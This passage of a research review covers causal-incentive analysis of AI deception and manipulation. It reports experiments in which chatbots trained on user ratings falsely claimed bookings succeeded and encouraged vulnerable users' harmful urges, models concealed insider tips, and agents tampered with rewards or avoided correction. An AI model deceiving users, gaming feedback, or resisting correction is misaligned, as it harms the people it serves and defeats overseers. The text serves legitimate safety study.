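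The subtractive test seems to give the better answer here. The additive test works when the agent could benefit from the changed opinion without showing the post that changed it. If the post and the opinion are valuable only together, the agent will keep showing the same post even when the person already holds the opinion, and the additive test wrongly indicates that the agent has no interest in the opinion. Manipulation may often work this way, as when a seller uses the same pitch to create a worry and then profit from it.

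### The incentive's criterion, and where the answers differ

Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the incentive. A diagram with one decision permits intent to influence X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Ward and colleagues proved this for their definition, and Carey extended the result to subtractive intent.

The proof reuses the earlier result that, without such a path, fixing X at its value under another policy leaves utility unchanged. If X belonged to a set that passed the test, the set would still pass without X, so it would not be minimal. X also cannot pass alone, because the rejected policy would then have to be as good as the chosen one even without fixing X. The proof of the other direction uses the copying model from the earlier proof. In that model, fixing X at 1 raises the rejected choice's utility from 0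 to 1, and fixing X at 0 lowers the chosen one's from 1 to 0.

In a particular model, intent and the incentive can still occur without each other. The incentive requires only that utility change, up or down, under every optimal policy, whereas intent requires that the influence close the gap in utility between the agent's policy and a rejected one. Three cases from the recommender show the difference.

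If a long film has the same total as the outrage post, the recommender has no incentive to influence opinion. A recommender that shows the outrage post still intends to influence opinion when that choice is compared with the calm post, because the film doesn't change either post's total.

Conversely, the recommender that can't tell settled users from swayable ones has the incentive, although it shows everybody calm posts. But it does not intend to keep people moderate, because it chose calm posts for their immediate clicks, and moderate opinions are slightly worse for its objective.

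In the third case, outrage makes users extreme about both politicians and the press. The agent has no incentive to change either opinion by itself, because either extreme opinion alone keeps later clicks high. Under both versions of intent, however, the agent intends to change both opinions. Guaranteeing one of them is enough for the additive test. Under the subtractive test, the two opinions qualify as a pair, and each opinion in the pair counts as intended.

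The largest difference is that the incentive is a fact about the real decision problem, whereas the authors evaluate intent in a diagram of the agent's own model. In another of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian was somebody else. A recommender whose model contained no link from posts to opinions could likewise polarize millions of people without intending to. The reverse case matters more to designers, because if they cut the path from opinion to reward but the system's model still contains it, the system could still try to change people despite the proof that the incentive is absent.

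### Fixing an outcome and watching the behaviour

Nobody can directly read the causal model inside a large AI system, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. They represent a system by the policies it adopts after different interventions on its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome makes it change its policy and no smaller guarantee does. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the system adopts an optimal policy after every intervention and resolves ties in favour of the alternative policy.

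Ward and colleagues first apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs past obstacles to a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put a coin in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents that had trained with coins in many places adapted to the coin's position, and Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents intended to get the coin.

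For language models the intervention is a change to the prompt. They tried several on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and counted a reply as a change of policy if its meaning was different:

| Situation | First reply | Added by the user | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fears a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Get emergency help, don't self-treat | An ambulance is coming | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
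| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana"; user asks about breakfast | Hints at a long yellow fruit | Maybe a banana? | Agrees |
| Same goal and question | Same hint | Maybe an apple? | Hints at the yellow fruit again |
| User wants French instructions for the explosive C-4 in English | Translates them | I already know how to make C-4 | Refuses |

On this evidence, GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help and to say "banana", but not to say "apple". In another conversation, the prompt included the condition that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it had to get "monkey" first, then steered the user to say "monkey" before moving on to "banana". Getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal, as defined earlier, and it concerned a person's behaviour. These are single conversations, with no count of how often each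 reply occurs, so they illustrate the method more than they measure anything about GPT-4.

The C-4 case shows how the method can mislead. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know how to make explosives. The paper offers two other explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 had not connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or perhaps naming C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A control would help to separate these explanations from the literal one. If GPT-4 also refused when the user wrote "I don't know how to make C-4", the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal, because that sentence doesn't guarantee that the user will know how to make it. The apple suggestion serves as this kind of control in the banana experiment.

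### Tests that remove the influence

The most direct recent extension is *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), which tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger and then had to report whether it had received non-public information. In one condition, its manager could learn about the tip only from the report, and in the other, she already knew about it. Shkolnikov measured each model's preference between "yes" and "no" from its internal scores before random sampling.

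With no money at stake, Amy's ignorance of the tip raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen. So the models' preference depended partly on whether they could affect what she believed. The effect also depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

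Shkolnikov gave Amy the belief she would have had after an honest report, so that concealment could achieve nothing. In Carey's terms this is close to a subtractive test. A year earlier, *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) used a similar contrast, comparing how far models' messages departed from their actions when a message could sway its recipient and when it couldn't. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee the outcome the system might be after and check whether its behavior changes. The two approaches can give different results. A recommender that faced users who were already polarized would keep showing political posts, and so pass Ward and colleagues' test as innocent, but it would switch to apolitical posts if it faced users whom no post could polarize.

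Shkolnikov also examined whose goal the models were serving. Telling the trading system to maximize returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits. The preference also rose by 3 points when concealment forfeited them, although a model seeking profit should have become more honest in that case. This comparison was exploratory, and the models scored below standard on checks of whether they had understood the payoffs. In another experiment, telling the models explicitly about the tactic of hiding the source raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and circumstances that favoured concealment. Shkolnikov concludes that none of this shows a model with a deceptive goal of its own. Ward and colleagues' definition of intent does not require one. For example, GPT-4's goal of eliciting "banana"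 came entirely from its instructions, but it would still have steered the user.

Other researchers edit many features of a situation and measure the effect of each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed an experiment on unsanctioned behaviour with 12 factors. If instrumental goals drive the behaviour, six of the factors, such as a threat to the model's continued operation, should affect it and the other six should not. *Why did my model do that* examined a simulation in which the model Kimi K2.5 often acted as a whistleblower. Kimi gave many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often, but removing the ethical content from the scenario had the largest effect on its behaviour. Asking a system why it tried to change someone is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment.

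### What the test takes for granted

An experimenter who adds a sentence to a prompt to fix one outcome can't assume that everything else stays the same, because language models are too sensitive to wording. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and inserted one sentence asserting that its second-choice action was correct. Although nothing in the world had changed, the model switched every time it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or above. A changed reply is therefore evidence of intent only if comparable sentences that don't fix the outcome fail to produce the same change.

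Sampling also adds noise. Shkolnikov found that, in cases where the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, often even though the model had scored a true answer higher. A difference between two replies may reflect only this noise, so a reliable test needs repeated runs or access to the model's scores.

A negative result is also weaker evidence against intent than it looks. The definition requires a minimal set of outcomes, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every set is infeasible. When the outrage post earns 0.6 clicks now, guaranteeing extreme opinions does not make the recommender switch, because calm posts would still earn only 1.1 clicks, against 1.2 for outrage. An experimenter who fixed opinion and saw no change could conclude only that opinion was not a sufficient reason by itself. The agent's alternatives can also be hard to list.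 A recommender chooses from a catalogue of posts, but a chatbot could have written almost anything, and its reply does not show which messages it was choosing between.

Looking inside the system may eventually help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes a model's internal representations to judge its behaviour against what it believes, not just against the true state of the world. But in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript. Behavioural evidence also has limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from its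 past behaviour, even if a model of the world guides the agent.

One might reply that beliefs and intentions are only summaries of behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes roughly this view, on the grounds that attributing beliefs and intentions to a system yields predictions about what it would do in other circumstances. This is a fair defence of the behavioural test, but it doesn't settle which system's behaviour we should look at.

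Many recommenders are model-free, meaning they learn which actions score well without learning a model of why. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares such systems with a legal definition under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper argues that training can take the place of the belief, since training makes actions that tend to produce the rewarded result more likely. It acknowledges that this may stretch the meaning of "belief".

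In the calm and outrage example, suppose a trained recommender has learned a score of 1.0 for outrage and 0.7 for calm, and we move it, without further training, to users who will hold extreme opinions whatever they see. It keeps showing outrage, so by the behavioural test it never intended to change anyone. If we train it afresh on those users, it learns that calm posts earn 1.1 and shows those, so the same test indicates intent. Kenton and colleagues propose treating the training process as the agent, which favours the second experiment. A company that tests only the finished system would miss that training selected outrage posts because they change people.

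## Language models rewarded for what their users believe

A recommender can gain clicks by changing what its users like. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can gain in a similar way by changing what they believe, including what they believe about its own work. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight and the booking system returns an error. The chatbot sees the error, but the user sees only the chatbot's reply. The diagram has a chance node for the booking result, with an information link into the reply, and three further arrows:

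reply → belief, belief → rating, reply → rating

The belief is about whether the flight is booked, and the rating is the utility. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain in another post for the Causal Incentives Working Group why a path like this is hard to avoid. People have to read a reply before they can rate it, so the reply can influence them first. They may also give a good rating to a credible summary that misses the key points. The path exists even in a conversation with a single reply.

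Invented ratings out of ten illustrate what the chatbot could gain. In this example, the booking failed, and the honest reply also suggests other flights, which is worth one point to users.

| | User believes the flight is booked | User believes it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Reply claims success | 9 | 4 |
| Reply reports the error | 10 | 5 |

If users believe what they read, the chatbot gets a reward of 9 for falsely claiming that the booking succeeded and 5 for reporting the error. The false claim would get only 4 if the user knew the truth, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's belief. A chatbot that makes the false claim also intends to influence that belief, because reporting the error would get 10 if the user were going to believe the booking had succeeded anyway.

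A chatbot could also raise its rating by convincing a doubtful user that a real booking had gone through, so none of this amounts to deception yet.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) formally defines deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and applies it to two small games. The definition uses structural causal games, which extend structural causal influence models to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities.

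Beliefs are defined in terms of decisions, so the diagram needs no belief node. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. In the flight example, the user's decision might be whether to buy a ticket elsewhere. The user would buy one after seeing the error, but not after seeing a confirmation from the airline. If the user reads the chatbot's claim and doesn't buy one, they believe that the flight is booked.

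This test doesn't require looking inside a person or a machine, but it detects only beliefs that affect the decision in the model. By this test, a user who never intended to buy another ticket has no belief about the booking.

Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

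Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The army knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees that choice, but not the army's strength, and decides whether to attack. It wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Suppose the opponent attacks only armies that retreat:

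| Army | Always defend | Defend if strong, retreat if weak |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (90%) | 3 | 3 |
| Weak (10%) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Always defending is the army's best policy. The opponent can't improve on its policy either, since nine out of ten armies that defend are strong. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing only its own policy.

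When the army is weak, it meets all three conditions. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3, which is more than 2.9, so the army intentionally causes the opponent to hold back. The opponent acts as it would if it had seen a strong army, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes the army is strong. The army does not believe this, because it defends whether it is strong or weak.

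But by the same test, the army doesn't believe that it is weak, even though it can observe its weakness directly. The third condition therefore covers agents that have no view on the matter as well as agents that know the truth. A chatbot that made up a confirmation without checking the booking system could count as deceiving its user. That seems right to me in this case, and people would ordinarily at least call the chatbot's claim dishonest.

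The conditions are also looser than the everyday idea because they don't require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose a user wrongly assumes that a fare includes luggage, and a chatbot with no belief about luggage persuades them to buy it by pointing out the low price. All three conditions hold if the user would have refused the fare had they known it didn't include luggage. Most people, though, would blame the chatbot only if it knew about the mistake and kept quiet.

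### What the arrows rule out

Deception requires intent, so the graphical criterion for intent also applies to deception. Ward and colleagues proved this criterion for models with one decision. If we hold the user's way of responding fixed, the user's decision becomes a chance node and the criterion applies. The chatbot can then deceive the user only if a directed path runs from its reply, through the user's decision, to its own utility.

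A second restriction follows from the definition of belief. A user who can see the booking result acts as someone who has seen it, so they can't also act as though they had seen the opposite, which they would have to do to count as believing it. An information link from a fact to the user's decision therefore rules out deception about that fact. In the flight example, showing users the booking system's response would be enough to prevent deception about the booking, whatever the chatbot's objective.

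Cutting the path from reply to decision is more drastic. In the second game of Sahbane and colleagues, S knows a number from 0 to 2, and T bets on it after hearing S's report. S usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten it gains more when T bets on the wrong number. An objective that ignored S's influence on T (a later section covers this kind) removed the deception, but S then learned nothing, because informing T was its only way to get any reward.

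Sahbane and colleagues instead used the definition as a filter during training. They started with a policy known to be honest and replaced it only with better policies that passed a check for deception in every possible setting of the game. This "shield" found the best honest policy in both games. The method needs a safe policy to start from and a complete causal model that includes the other agent, and the number of settings to check would quickly become unmanageable for a chatbot.

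The definition also assumes that both sides are in the same game, which may be false. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1. A human evaluator can see its capabilities and wants to deploy it only if it reports them honestly. The system wrongly believes that the evaluator can't see them and wants to reject capable systems. It therefore always reports low capabilities and expects always to be deployed, but the evaluator rejects it whenever it is highly capable.

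No single diagram predicts this outcome, because it is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the imagined one. The paper's remedy is to give each agent its own diagram, which includes what that agent thinks the other agents' diagrams look like. By the definition above, the system has not deceived anyone, since the evaluator never held a false belief, so counting only successful deception would miss the attempt.

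### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn from users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process. They generated about 130,000 opening situations of four kinds:

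| Situation | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event, with a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
| Asking whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | Having gone ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
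| Talking to a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Asking a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although at first the chatbot showed almost none of it except in the advice conversations. It also developed in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

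In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose encouragement gains g rating points from a gameable user and loses l points from anyone else, and a share p of users are gameable. A chatbot that can't tell them apart gains from encouraging everyone only if

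$$p\,g > (1 - p)\,l$$

At 2%, g would have to be more than 49 times l. But if the chatbot can tell users apart, it can encourage only the gameable ones and gain g from each, however few there are.

The chatbot could also learn to target gameable users from cues unrelated to vulnerability. In the main experiment, it was given notes describing these users as gullible or overdependent on it. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster from these notes than from those on gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted more caution. When the opening situations were identical and it had to identify users from their later messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

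### Attempts to repair the training

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so a company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was fixed. The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour anyway. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

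The second repair used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

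In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's responses and that hiding an error was deceptive.

The diagram helps explain this result. Filtering out false claims makes it harder for the system to raise its rating by making the user believe that the flight is booked. It leaves open a second path, through the user's wish to travel, because a user who no longer wants the flight won't mind that it isn't booked. Ward, Everitt and colleagues predicted a similar difficulty for helper systems that advise people on what feedback to give. The person still lies on a path from the system's behaviour to its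 reward, and the system now also has an incentive to deceive the helper.

### How well the diagram predicted the results

The booking experiment fits the diagram closely because the chatbot could see the error, the user couldn't, and training produced false claims that raised the rating. But in the therapy and political conversations, users already wanted encouragement or agreement, so a reply could please them without changing any belief. That gain runs along the direct arrow from reply to rating, so an objective that removed only the path through belief would leave this kind of flattery in place, even though it can do great harm.

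Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the chatbot mostly exploits faults in how users already give feedback. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values.

A more direct test of the path through belief would be to send every simulated user an email from the airline reporting the failed booking, then train the chatbot again from scratch. If it had learned to claim success because of what users believed as a result, it should now learn to report the error. In the invented table, a false claim would earn 4 from these users and an honest reply 5.

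No one could have predicted from the diagram how quickly training would produce these strategies, or that it would do so despite safety training. The diagram does allow for targeting, because an instrumental control incentive needs to be present for only one kind of observation. But it does not show that 2% of users is enough for targeting to emerge, or that a favourite colour can serve as the cue.

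The diagram also does not describe how a model will reason about what it has learned. When the researchers asked a therapy chatbot to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's benefit. In one case it planned to validate a man's belief that he needed methamphetamine for his job, partly to keep him coming back. It planned to challenge the belief when the same man was described as open to other ways of managing stress. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply. A monitor that looked for openly stated bad motives would have missed most of these cases.

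All these users were simulated, and a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. The experiments show what behavior training can produce when approval is this easy to exploit, but they don't show how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

### Measured effects on real people

Experiments with people provide evidence for the arrow from reply to belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either read cards arguing for one side or talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could commit some of their payment to it.

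When the model was told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its responses in the policy conversations contained one. When it was given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive, 8.8% did. Both versions changed more policy opinions than the cards did, and they did not differ significantly in effectiveness. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure how much a model influences people.

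The effects were largest for investments and smallest for health. When given only the hidden goal, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences about supplements. Results from India differed from the other two countries' on most measures, so a company can't safely assume that the arrow is equally strong for all its users.

These studies measure how much a model can change people's beliefs when a prompt, rather than training on ratings, gives it that goal. Some of the changes in opinion may have come from good arguments. The studies therefore support the first arrow of the diagram, but they don't test whether rewarding a model for approval leads it to exploit that influence.

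### When the judge sees less than the model

An obvious improvement is to replace users' approval with the verdict of a careful judge who rewards true answers, which works if the judge can see the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an infallible video system that checks all of a football referee's offside calls afterwards. A referee rewarded for each correct call does best by reporting what they think most likely, even though some of their calls will be wrong. For failed bookings, a company could similarly check its own logs instead of asking users.

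The harder problem concerns facts that the judge can't see, which the paper calls latent. It defines a truthful answer as one that is correct and an honest answer as the one the system considers most likely. The judge E forms a best guess about the fact, and the system's answer D earns

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A system that always gives the answer the judge would consider correct is an "evaluation simulator". The political chatbot that repeated its users' views back to them was nearly one.

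The first of two main theorems covers judges who make learnable mistakes during training. Mistakes are learnable if the system can sometimes predict that the judge's answer will differ from the most likely truth. For example, a system might assign an 80% chance of a bug to a program that passes every test. If the reviewer approves 95% of such programs, the average reward is 0.95 for answering "correct" and 0.05 for the honest answer, "incorrect". Every optimal system therefore gives the dishonest answer. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the reviewer knew the truth but recorded the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the average reward would be 0.74 for the honest answer and 0.26 for the dishonest one.

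The second theorem, the impossibility result, applies even if the judge makes no mistakes during training. Its proof compares the goal of giving the most likely true answer with the goal of giving the judge's answer. While the judge is always right, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals, so no reward during training can distinguish them. The goals require different answers if the judge would be wrong in some situation outside the training data, such as when a program has a flaw too subtle for any reviewer to find. A system that had learned to give the judge's answer would have performed perfectly in training, but in that situation it would report what the reviewer would believe.

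The result assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. It proves that such a method may produce an evaluation simulator, but doesn't give the probability. The theorem wouldn't apply to a method that favoured honest systems, but its designers would need evidence other than good answers in training to believe that it did.

Other assumptions make the setting simpler than real life: the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, every question clearly refers to one of them, and the system is never mistaken about what it observes. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make honest reporting harder, since it is unclear what an honest answer is when a question refers to nothing in the system's model.

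The first theorem assumes that an answer affects the reward only directly, so the judge must reach a verdict independently and then compare it with the answer. A user who rates a chatbot's flight booking has no independent verdict, because their belief about the booking comes from the chatbot's reply. The chatbot can therefore get a high rating by changing what the user believes as well as by predicting it, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

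The second theorem means that giving the judge more information helps only with the facts the judge can now see. Debates, helper systems and expert reviewers can reduce the number of situations in which the judge would be wrong, but the theorem still applies if even one remains.

The remaining option is to base part of a system's reward on its internal workings. Ward, Everitt and colleagues warn that this creates a new path to the reward. If training can shape those workings, and an interpreter's reading of them affects the reward, the system has an incentive to make them look harmless.

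The available tools for reading beliefs are also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four kinds of lie detector. Across 31 open models prompted to lie, the detectors generally did better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to give answers that contradicted beliefs visible in their written reasoning. On these models, detectors that used internal activations or the probabilities of possible answers were much less accurate. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney's selection of models favoured those whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning.

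## Current-reward optimization and learning that the agent cannot steer

People's standards for judging a recommender or chatbot are part of the world the system acts on, so it can gain by changing them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analysed several objectives meant to remove this incentive and identified the assumptions each one needs. The paper mainly covers agents that tamper with the program that computes their reward, but the same diagrams apply when a person's preferences or feedback replace that program.

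### A reward function inside the world

At each time step t, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent chooses an action $A_t$, which helps to determine the next state. A reward parameter $\Theta_t$ fixes which reward function is in force, and the agent receives

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

For a recommender, $S_t$ might be the feed in front of a user and $\Theta_t$ the user's tastes. For a chatbot that learns from ratings, $\Theta_t$ might be the feedback it has received so far. If actions can change the parameter, an action can affect the next reward along two paths:

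A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

Designers want the agent to improve the feed, which is the path through S₂. The path through Θ₂ involves changing the person, and by the graphical criterion it permits an instrumental control incentive on Θ₂.

Everitt and colleagues use the word "tampering" more narrowly. Designers usually expect the reward function to match their intentions only under certain conditions, such as nobody editing its code or pressuring the people who give feedback. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking one of these conditions. The diagram's arrows don't show these conditions, so a recommender that wins someone over to jazz can have the same diagram as one that frightens them into reading the news all day.

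The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designers want the agent to gather diamonds, so the correct reward values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If it walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both values. Two other tiles each flip one of the values between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes whatever reward it receives, sets both values to +1 and then gathers both rocks and diamonds.

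### Scoring the future with today's preferences

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was for the agent to predict the states that each plan would lead to, then score those states with the reward function in force at the moment of planning. This is current-reward optimization. An agent planning at time k changes its objective as follows:

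$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The agent can't influence $\Theta_k$, because the parameter already has its value when the agent acts.

In the calm and outrage example, the user's opinion acts as the reward parameter, and the recommender chose the outrage post only because extreme users click more later. If the user starts out moderate and the recommender scores the later feed by the user's current opinion, the outrage post earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 instead of 1.0. The calm post still earns 0.7, so the recommender shows it.

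The company has to predict how today's user would have judged the later feed. It can't wait and count the later clicks, because if the user has become extreme, those clicks will reflect the new tastes. Everitt and colleagues noted in their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward parameter. But a recommender has to estimate its users' tastes from their past behaviour, and it will sometimes get them wrong.

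Fixing the parameter also does not stop an agent from giving the reward function false information about the state of the world. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Similarly, the chatbot that falsely claims to have booked a flight earns a high rating even if its user's tastes don't change. For this separate problem, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the state, which works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

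### Planning around a change of goal

A current-reward agent makes a new plan at each step, using the reward function in force at that step. It may therefore push rocks into the goal area for a while, then push them out again after receiving a correction. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent by how they deal with it.

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve the later reward function. Changes to the parameter then matter to it again, because they change what it will do:

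A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Here R₃ is the reward that today's parameter assigns to the third state. The agent can raise it by ensuring that tomorrow's decision still serves today's goal. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their goals for this reason.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions, even though it won't. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that don't resist interruption.

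An example with invented scores shows how differently the two approaches treat a person. A recommender has a user who currently likes cooking videos. Today it can show another cooking video or an introductory documentary, which the user would enjoy slightly more and which would turn them into a documentary fan. Tomorrow it will show whatever the user likes most by then, which for a documentary fan means advanced documentaries. Judged by the user's tastes today, those score only 0.1.

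| Shown today | Score today | Tomorrow's score, as a TI-considering agent predicts it | Total | Tomorrow's score, as a TI-ignoring agent assumes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Documentary | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The TI-considering recommender withholds the documentary so that the user won't acquire a new interest. It still has an incentive to control the user's tastes, but now it gains by keeping them as they are. The TI-ignoring recommender shows the documentary because it suits the user's current tastes. Those tastes change as a side effect, and the next day the recommender chooses items that suit the new ones.

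### The assumptions behind the proofs

Everitt and colleagues prove a result for each kind of agent from three assumptions about the reward parameter:

- It is **private**: it doesn't directly affect the state of the world.
- It is **uninformative**: it reveals nothing about how the state will change.
- Rewards are **state-based**: today's reward function judges later states, and is indifferent to what the later reward function will be.

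Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent can gain from influencing the parameter only by preserving it. A TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by influencing it, and this result requires only the private and state-based assumptions.

We can check the second result by following the arrows out of Θ₂. The private assumption rules out an arrow to the next state, and the state-based assumption rules out an arrow to a reward judged by today's parameter. There is no arrow to the agent's next action because a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later actions won't take the new parameter into account. The only arrow left leads to Θ₃, where the same argument applies, so no directed path runs from the action through a later parameter to the reward. In the TI-considering agent's diagram, the arrow to the next action remains, so the result for that agent also requires the parameter to be uninformative.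 Otherwise the agent might change the reward function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would help it predict something else.

The assumption that the parameter is private can fail even when the parameter is a piece of code. If other people or programs can read an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by changing that function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

In the grid, these differences decide what each agent gathers. The table shows the outcome for a simplified case with one rock and one diamond:

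| Agent | Final values (diamond, rock) | What it gathers | Reward by its own final values | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | both | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | −1, +1 | the rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | +1, −1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent walks around the user to avoid correction, and it leaves the value tiles alone. The TI-ignoring agent sets out to gather rocks, passes the user on the way, and pursues diamonds from then on. It doesn't seek correction, and it would have no reason to go to the user if the user stood in a far corner.

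Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Designers may also make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, which evaluates an action by what the agent will actually do next, are naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which evaluates an action by the best thing the agent could do next, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

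### Learning a goal without choosing it

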